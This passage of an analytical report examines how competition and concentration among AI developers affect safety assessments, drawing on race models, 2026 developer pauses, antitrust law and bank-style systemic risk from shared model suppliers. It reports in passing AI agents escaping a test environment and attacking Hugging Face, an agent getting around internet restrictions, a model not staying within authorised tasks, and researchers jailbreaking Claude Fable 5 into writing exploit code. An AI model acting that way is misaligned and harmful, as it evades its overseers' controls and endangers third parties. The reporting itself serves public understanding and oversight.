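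Concentration among suppliers may help in a similar way. Akimitsu cites Sastry and others, who observed that governments can control computing power partly because so few companies produce it. A rule for AI chips needs only a few manufacturers to cooperate, whereas a rule for software would have to reach everyone with a copy.

The arithmetic depends on the risk at each company staying the same when its rivals disappear. That risk might fall because the company would be under less pressure to hurry, or rise because customers and staff who disliked its conduct would have fewer places to go. A mistake by one of three large developers would probably also affect more people than a mistake by one of ten small ones.

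Large developers are also harder to constrain. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a dominant firm can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, since it helps the firm stay dominant. Governments may also hesitate to confront a company they need. Kirkwood argues that efforts to restrain Nvidia, already largely stalled, are at risk because governments want its help building their own AI infrastructure.

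Inspectors also learn less in a concentrated market because they have fewer developers to compare. With ten developers, they can ask why one reports far fewer incidents than the rest, or why one calls a precaution impractical when the other nine take it. They can't make such comparisons with only one developer, and two or three can easily explain away their differences.

The argument for concentration is therefore stronger for finding problems than for acting on them. If ten developers of equal size serve a country and a regulator suspends one for failing a safety assessment, the country loses a tenth of its supply and customers have nine alternatives. If there are only two, suspending one removes half the supply, and the other may not have enough chips to make up the shortfall. The regulator would have only two companies to inspect, but it might be unwilling to suspend either.

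## What does competition between developers do to safety assessments?

Competitive pressure may affect how thoroughly developers test their models. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Precautions can also require scarce chips. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin.

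Competition may lead a developer to ignore a bad test result, or to change its standards so that the result no longer counts as bad.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme kind of competition, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

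A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, s. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its project is now ε less likely to succeed, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least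 en.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, or takes every precaution if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake it.

The table applies their formulas to races where µ = 2, which means capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

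| Probability of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble on safety. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take that gamble. For example, when the importance of capability (µ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

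Capability evaluations provide this kind of knowledge. A developer learns from them how strong its own model is, and its rivals learn the same from a published system card. In the table, publication raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent for two bitter rivals but hardly changes it for five. This is a weak argument for keeping results secret. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it hinders public debate about the dangers.

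### What happens if an assessor restrains one team?

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is 1. The leading team has a capability of 1.5 and its only rival has 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. An assessor then forces only the leader to raise its safety level to 0.9. The leader's score, which is its capability minus its safety level, falls to 0.6. The rival can now win the race with a safety level of almost 0.6, which reduces the risk to about 40 per cent even though the more careful team loses.

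If a third team with a capability of 1.1 joins, the second team still has to stay ahead of it when the assessor restrains the leader. The second team therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk rises from 70 to 90 per cent. If the assessor could hold all three teams to 0.9, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

The effect of assessing one developer depends on how close its rivals are to each other, and the assessor can't learn this by testing that developer's model.

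These results come from a deliberately simple model with one winner, one choice of safety level and a disaster that hurts everybody equally. Only the winner's precautions matter. Real developers sell similar products at the same time, can change their precautions as they go, and may gain customers by being careful. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. This is a good reason to expect competition to reduce dangers to customers, but not necessarily to other people. A hospital, for example, will pay for fewer wrong diagnoses but has much less reason to pay extra so that a stranger can't use the same model to make a weapon.

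Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds, and a team that ignores safety moves faster and saves money but may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that somebody exposes an unsafe team. If that happens, customers reject the team's product and it earns nothing that round.

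Assessors could make that exposure more likely. In the 2020 model, teams share each round's earnings in proportion to their speed. If an unsafe team is one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, it gets 60 per cent instead of 50. A one-in-six chance of exposure brings its expected share back to 50 per cent. If precautions cost money as well as time, or the final prize is large, the chance of exposure has to be higher to offset the advantage of being unsafe. Even so, one developer's assessment can reduce the pressure on the others if it is public and customers act on it.

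*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model with a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, so they have less to gain by beating a rival.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. The participants had much less at stake than a company's directors do, but the result fits the theory's prediction that weaker teams take more risks.

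Whether racing benefits a developer is also debatable. Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If they are right, a developer that believes it has to race may be wrong about its own interests, and evidence of danger in its own model could persuade it to slow down.

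### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. That baseline rises whenever a rival releases something more dangerous.

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 5 per cent riskier than the most dangerous model already on the market. If the first model has a risk of 100 units, the second may have 105 and the third 110.25, because its developer compares it with the second. If every developer uses the full allowance, the risk rises by 63 per cent after ten further releases and by 165 per cent after twenty, even though every assessor applies the rule correctly. Comparing every new model with the first would limit the total increase to 5 per cent.

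OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both a fixed baseline and one that depends on competitors. To decide whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release doesn't change the answer. But the group of company leaders who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient also considers the risk from other developers' models, so the standard for safeguards could still depend on the competition.

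The argument for assessing marginal risk is that if attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere, withholding a new one prevents no harm and deprives the public of its benefits. This holds if the same attackers can use the existing model just as cheaply and easily, and if that model will stay available. Nobody can recall an open model that people have downloaded, but a company can still restrict one that runs on its own servers. The argument also requires that the new release not attract more attackers or encourage a rival to release something worse.

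The defence works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who already has a suitable model gains little from a second one. But if two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

### When a rival's release changes the rules

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

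Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The conditions rule out some bad behaviour, such as quietly matching a careless rival, but the last one offers limited protection. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 out of 100 and a rival's rate 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41 and still satisfy that condition. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on overall risk, which has the same weakness as the 5 per cent rule, because a series of increases could each be too small to count as meaningful.

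The clause was probably still in force in early December 2026, because OpenAI does not seem to have published the revised framework it was working on in August.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to say that the company would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

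The three-team race shows why a careful developer might want such an exception. If it stops while two less careful rivals are close together, they may cut their precautions further. But in the two-team race, strict restraint by the leader made everyone safer. A developer that wants to use the exception therefore needs good evidence about its rivals, but it also has a strong interest in concluding that they are close behind and careless.

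### The pauses of 2026

Despite these rules, both companies held back some of their work in 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements while it decided whether the model's cyber capability was Critical.

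OpenAI stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, said that people could not continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

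A wider pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed several security breaches, including one where an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks during internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed it had held the model back and said its new safety cases and alignment requirements were slowing its releases.

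Anthropic's main pause delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first, and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. It had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

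The cases at OpenAI are good evidence that an assessment can stop a release or a training run despite competition. OpenAI held back a model it could have sold, and its leaders later said that the September pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* on the critic's blog Tech Trenches points out, outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work that would decide when training could begin. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

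### Did the pauses slow the field?

One developer's pause delays the most advanced models only if that developer is ahead. Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks while its rivals carry on at the same speed. If it was three months ahead, the next advance arrives six weeks late, but if it was only two weeks ahead, the delay is two weeks, because the second developer reaches that advance first.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay could slow the field by anywhere from zero to slightly more than six weeks. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the strongly partisan website Freedom Bunker, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

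The companies that paused kept releasing products. OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after its September pause, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed the shelved GPT-6.1. Webtekno reported that it was unclear whether the September pause was still in force at the end of November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The field may have moved more slowly than it would have without the pauses, but these events give little sign that it slowed much.

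A pause can also influence rivals by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei describing asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei says that other companies then become more interested in those practices. Zvi likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

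There is some evidence for the influence Amodei describes. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that after he called in September for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But a company can more easily copy a rival's use of evaluators than its six-week delay, because evaluators don't necessarily keep a product off the market.

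### From single pauses to common rules

Developers have said that they find it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026, leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination within the industry, and finally international cooperation. The four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman later stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

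Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may help outsiders find problems, but a company can leave if it thinks its rivals are getting ahead.

On 30 November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed industry-wide standards. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of developers and societies. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a new Anthropic rule under which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier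 developer wait 60 to 90 days. He would also let regulators block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the cost of their September pause as a reason for common standards. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not suggest a way to enforce the limits.

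Amodei's proposal would keep individual assessments but attach the same consequence to them at every company. This would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within the United States, but it would depend heavily on the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials in check, and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

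A law in one country can also slow its developers only until foreign ones catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei, who rarely puts that lead at more than six to twelve months, has much more faith in a domestic slowdown. They disagree mainly about how quickly researchers will learn to make very capable AI safe. If one or two years are enough, a domestic law could slow development for much of that time.

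### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce the danger by making agreements, sharing technology or merging. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from doing these things. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of development as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

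A developer that delays a model because of its own tests faces much less legal risk, since it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk begins when it makes the delay conditional on a rival's promise.

In September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies that make these chatbots. According to Tom's Hardware, the subscribers claim that the companies had been coordinating a slowdown since the July letter, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety but object to private companies arranging this among themselves.

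Lawyers disagree about how courts should decide such a case. According to Clubic, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told journalists that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thought developers would have been wiser to talk about writing safety protocols together and to treat slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects restrictions that are necessary to a useful collaboration.

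Official guidance on collaboration between competitors would help. The US government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was sufficient or agencies should clarify it. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI said none was necessary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks without one.

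A broad exemption from competition law carries risks. Developers that agree on a safety threshold also influence when each other's products can go on sale, and a threshold that suits the largest companies may exclude smaller ones. Developers may also agree to do no more than the standard requires. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to improve on the legal limits, for which the European Commission fined them about $1 billion under competition law.

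It would be safer to let developers share test methods, incident reports and evidence about dangers, and to leave decisions about delays to a public authority. If a law required every developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree on a delay with each other. Such a law would be politically difficult to pass. Trump has called warnings about AI taking over the world a hoax, and Congress had not passed Amodei's proposals when he repeated his call in November.

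### Losing control without a failed test

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition might also weaken human control even when every AI system works as intended. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

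Competition makes it hard for companies to keep people in charge of decisions. Suppose ten companies set their prices with AI, and a manager at each approves every change. One company removes its manager, reacts faster than the others and takes some of their customers, so the other nine remove their managers too. An assessor could test all ten systems and find that each follows its instructions, makes few errors and refuses harmful requests. Yet people no longer make the decisions, and any company that put its manager back would lose sales. The same could happen in armies, newsrooms and government offices, and changes in one place could speed up changes in others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby against the taxes that support the unemployed.

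An important objection to this argument is that if AI systems do what people want, people could ask them to predict such problems and help prevent them. Voters would still have the right to tax AI profits, share out ownership or require human approval for important decisions. People would lose control completely only if they kept accepting changes they could see were bad for them. That seems unlikely unless the systems are misleading them, which would mean that at least one system has failed.

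The objection is persuasive for a country with a working government, because its legislature can require all ten companies to keep their managers, but it is less persuasive for competition between countries. Two governments may both understand that they are handing too many military decisions to AI, and each may continue because it expects the other to. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen but does not measure how likely it is. An assessor who wanted evidence could ask how often people overrule a system and whether they still know enough to do so. If people at one company almost never overruled its system, making only that company slow down would help its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to all of them.

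## What does an individual assessment miss when many users depend on the same models?

Suppose two hospitals want an AI model to help their doctors read scans. Model A is out of service 1 per cent of the time. Model B is out of service 2 per cent of the time, independently of A. An assessor who looks at each hospital separately should recommend A to both. If they follow this advice, both hospitals will be without a working model 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If one of them chose B instead, both would be without a model only when A and B failed at the same time, which is 0.02 per cent of the time, or less than two hours a year. Recommending the more reliable model to each hospital therefore makes a joint failure fifty times as likely.

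How much this matters depends on how bad a joint failure is. A hospital that loses its model can send urgent scans to the other hospital, unless that one has lost its model too. But if the hospitals choose different models, exactly one of them would lack a model about 3 per cent of the time. Different models are better overall only if a joint outage does more than about three times as much harm as an outage at one hospital. An assessor can't tell whether it does by examining model A, or even one hospital's use of it.

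### How bank regulators met this problem

Microprudential regulation tries to keep each bank sound. A supervisor checks, for example, whether a bank has enough capital (its owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and whether it has put too much into one kind of investment. Macroprudential regulation tries to keep the whole financial system stable, so it also considers what banks have in common and how trouble at one spreads to others. Regulators gave the macroprudential approach much more weight after the 2008 financial crisis. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* links this shift to the "fallacy of composition", the mistaken belief that a financial system is stable if each institution in it is.

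According to Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, that belief did a lot of damage before the crisis. Banks used increasingly elaborate financial instruments that seemed to offer each institution good returns for very little risk, and almost nobody considered how the instruments affected the stability of the system.

May also co-wrote *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011), which models the problem mathematically. In the model, several banks divide their money among the same investments, whose losses are independent of one another. A bank fails if its total loss exceeds a threshold. If k banks fail at once, the cost to society is kˢ. When s is 1, ten failures cost ten times as much as one, and when s is 2, they cost a hundred times as much. Values above 1 are plausible because an economy can cope with isolated failures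 but struggles when many banks fail together.

An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose there are two banks and two investments. Each investment has a 9 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of its value and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. A bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money.

| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
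| Each bank buys a different investment | 10% | 1% |
| Both banks split their money equally | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A bank that buys only one investment fails if that investment falls by 40 per cent or becomes worthless. A bank that splits its money equally between two investments survives a 40 per cent fall in one, because it loses only 20 per cent overall. It fails only if one becomes worthless or both fall by 40 per cent. A supervisor who wants to protect one bank should therefore tell it to split its money. But if both banks do this, they own the same investments, so whenever one fails, the other fails too.

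The regulator should still prefer that both banks split their money unless two failures together cost more than ten times as much as one (s above about 3.3 in the model). The regulator's dilemma is that the safest choice for each bank may not be the safest for the system, and which matters more depends on how quickly the costs grow. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) summarizes the result as follows: making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

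With more banks and investments, there are better compromises in which each bank spreads its money widely but differently from the others. Beale and colleagues found that two quantities, how much risk the banks take and how much their investments differ, largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. A regulator can calculate both from individual banks' holdings, as long as someone combines the figures.

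### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hospitals choosing an AI supplier are in a similar position to these banks, though there are important differences. Each hospital has good reason to pick the most reliable model, and the harm from an outage probably grows faster than the number of hospitals affected, because fewer nearby hospitals can take their patients.

A bank in trouble can cause other banks to fail. It may be unable to repay what it owes them, and it may have to sell its investments quickly, which lowers the value of the same investments at other banks. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* gives an example with two funds that each hold three assets. After a shock, one fund sells everything. The funds' combined value falls by 67 per cent if they share one asset and by 75 per cent if they share two.

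AI outages should be easier to contain than bank failures because an outage at one hospital doesn't damage the model at another. The nearest equivalent to contagion between banks is overload, when the users of a failed model all move to one that doesn't have the capacity for them. Journalists suggested this explanation when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search tool Perplexity had outages on the same day in June 2024, although the companies did not confirm it. Most AI outages also end within hours, while a failed bank rarely reopens. But everyone who depends on the same model can lose it in the same minute, which leaves no time to protect users who have not yet been affected.

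AI regulators also lack the kind of data that central banks have, and they have no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Banks regularly report what they own and owe, but nobody keeps a record of which hospitals rely on which model for which tasks. And no authority can create a spare frontier model the way a central bank can create money to lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, drew a similar contrast between financial failures and cyberattacks in *Agents of change* (2026). When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects its customers' money, and a large bank has debt that can absorb losses so its services continue. Breeden asked whether regulated firms need comparable protection against cyberattacks, such as systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions. Ukraine's banks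 began a programme of this kind in 2022.

### How many firms share a supplier?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission until January 2025, worried that many financial firms would build on the same underlying model or data and so make the same trades at the same time. In 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that a resulting crisis was nearly unavoidable within a decade unless regulators acted. This could happen even if the model works properly. If it gives a thousand investors reasonable advice to sell, the price may collapse because they all sell together.

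Breeden raised the same possibility for AI agents that trade, but said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. So Gensler's scenario is still a forecast. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's central bank on simulations that test which features of an agent's design lead to herding. There is better evidence that firms share suppliers.

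The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and outside companies supplied a third of the reported uses, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most commonly named suppliers in each category accounted for 73 per cent of mentions for cloud services, 44 per cent for models and 33 per cent for data.

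Those percentages count how often firms named a supplier, so a tool for drafting emails counts as much as one that approves loans. Only 17 per cent of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers such as OpenAI sell, so the survey is fairly good evidence of shared cloud services and weaker evidence of dependence on frontier models. But according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, the firms expected dependence on critical outside suppliers to increase systemic risk more than anything else over the next three years.

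Newer figures suggest that firms have moved in that direction. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the financial firms surveyed had built internal workflows on outside foundation models. OpenAI's models were in use at 76 per cent of firms, Google's at 57 per cent and Anthropic's at 35 per cent. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80 per cent. This survey is international and used different questions, so the change since 2024 is hard to measure.

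In the Cambridge figures, 76% of firms use OpenAI and 57% use Google, so at least 33% must use both. Having two suppliers protects a firm only if each can do the other's work. A bank that uses OpenAI's model for customer service and Google's for detecting fraud may instead be exposed to interruptions at both companies.

Several official bodies now treat dependence on the same models as a threat to financial stability. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such threats in the UK, identified concentration among model suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance and recommended AI-specific stress tests. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank said it would run a new edition of its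 survey in 2026, and that a group of firms and experts it had set up was working on concentration among model suppliers.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, has given similar warnings. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote in August 2026 about the cyberattacks that frontier models make possible. According to SiliconANGLE, he said that major financial firms often use technology from the same outside companies, so a breach at one supplier could compromise many firms. In this case, AI makes sharing suppliers riskier even if the suppliers sell no AI.

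None of these bodies has shown that a bank would stop working if it lost its model. To show this, supervisors would need to know which tasks each bank has handed over to its model, whether people could still do them, and how long the bank could wait.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a leading AI model suddenly became unavailable because of a US government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

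The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive had not ordered it to cut off. Its other models stayed available. 9to5Mac reports that open conversations with Fable ended in an error, new ones ran on the older Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, and software that called Fable directly stopped getting answers until somebody changed its settings. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

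The cause was a safety finding about one deployment. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. By its account, the marginal risk was very small. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check its claims.

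The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day after an absence of almost 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for later models and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to bring the controls back, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

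Withdrawing a model that many people depend on can cause harm, though assessors usually treat it as the safe option. If thousands of hospitals had relied on Fable for diagnosis, switching it off might have done more harm than leaving it on with a minor flaw for the two weeks Anthropic took to build the filter. No one could have settled this from Amazon's report, because it didn't cover who depended on the model. Regulators need to know more about a model's users before acting on a failed test when many people depend on it.

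### What Mark Carney concluded

Two days after the suspension began, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option." Carney, who was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis and later of the Bank of England, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

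Carney compared the situation to the links between banks in 2008 and spoke of "model risk", according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Hemmadi (2026), in *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*, reports that he wanted countries to have redundancy and diversification in the AI they use for security and critical systems. His argument is macroprudential because he saw a danger in customers' combined reliance on Anthropic, even though he did not think that its product was bad or that any customer had been foolish to buy it.

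The suspension is only moderate evidence for his view. Fable had been available for three days, so few organisations could have built anything important on it, and most users could move to Opus 4.8 at once. Losing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be a much more severe test. The episode did reveal a cause of failure that a model's reliability figures would not include, since the servers worked throughout.

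It also revealed a weakness in the usual advice to have a second supplier. Sobhan reports that in the same month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. A Canadian bank with contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had two suppliers exposed to decisions by the same government. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. Like model B in the hospital example, a national model might be worth having even if it were less capable than the American ones. It is harder to say whether it would justify the cost of training, especially if an open model run on the country's own computers would be good enough.

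### An outage that had nothing to do with the model

Most interruptions have more ordinary causes. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the service that lets other companies' software use its models were largely unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI later explained that it had installed new monitoring software, which overloaded the systems that control its server clusters. Engineers struggled to remove the software because they needed those same systems to do so.

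OpenAI had tested the change on a smaller cluster and found no problem, because the overload occurred only in clusters above a certain size. The failure was unrelated to the models' capabilities or behavior. A customer using one OpenAI model as a backup for another would have lost both.

A supplier can cause a bigger disruption without being attacked or going offline itself. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. Breeden uses this case to describe a similar risk from AI. Frontier models are finding many software flaws that firms need to repair quickly, but a repair can itself be faulty, and if many firms install the same one at once, their systems may all fail at the same time.

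### Rules for critical suppliers

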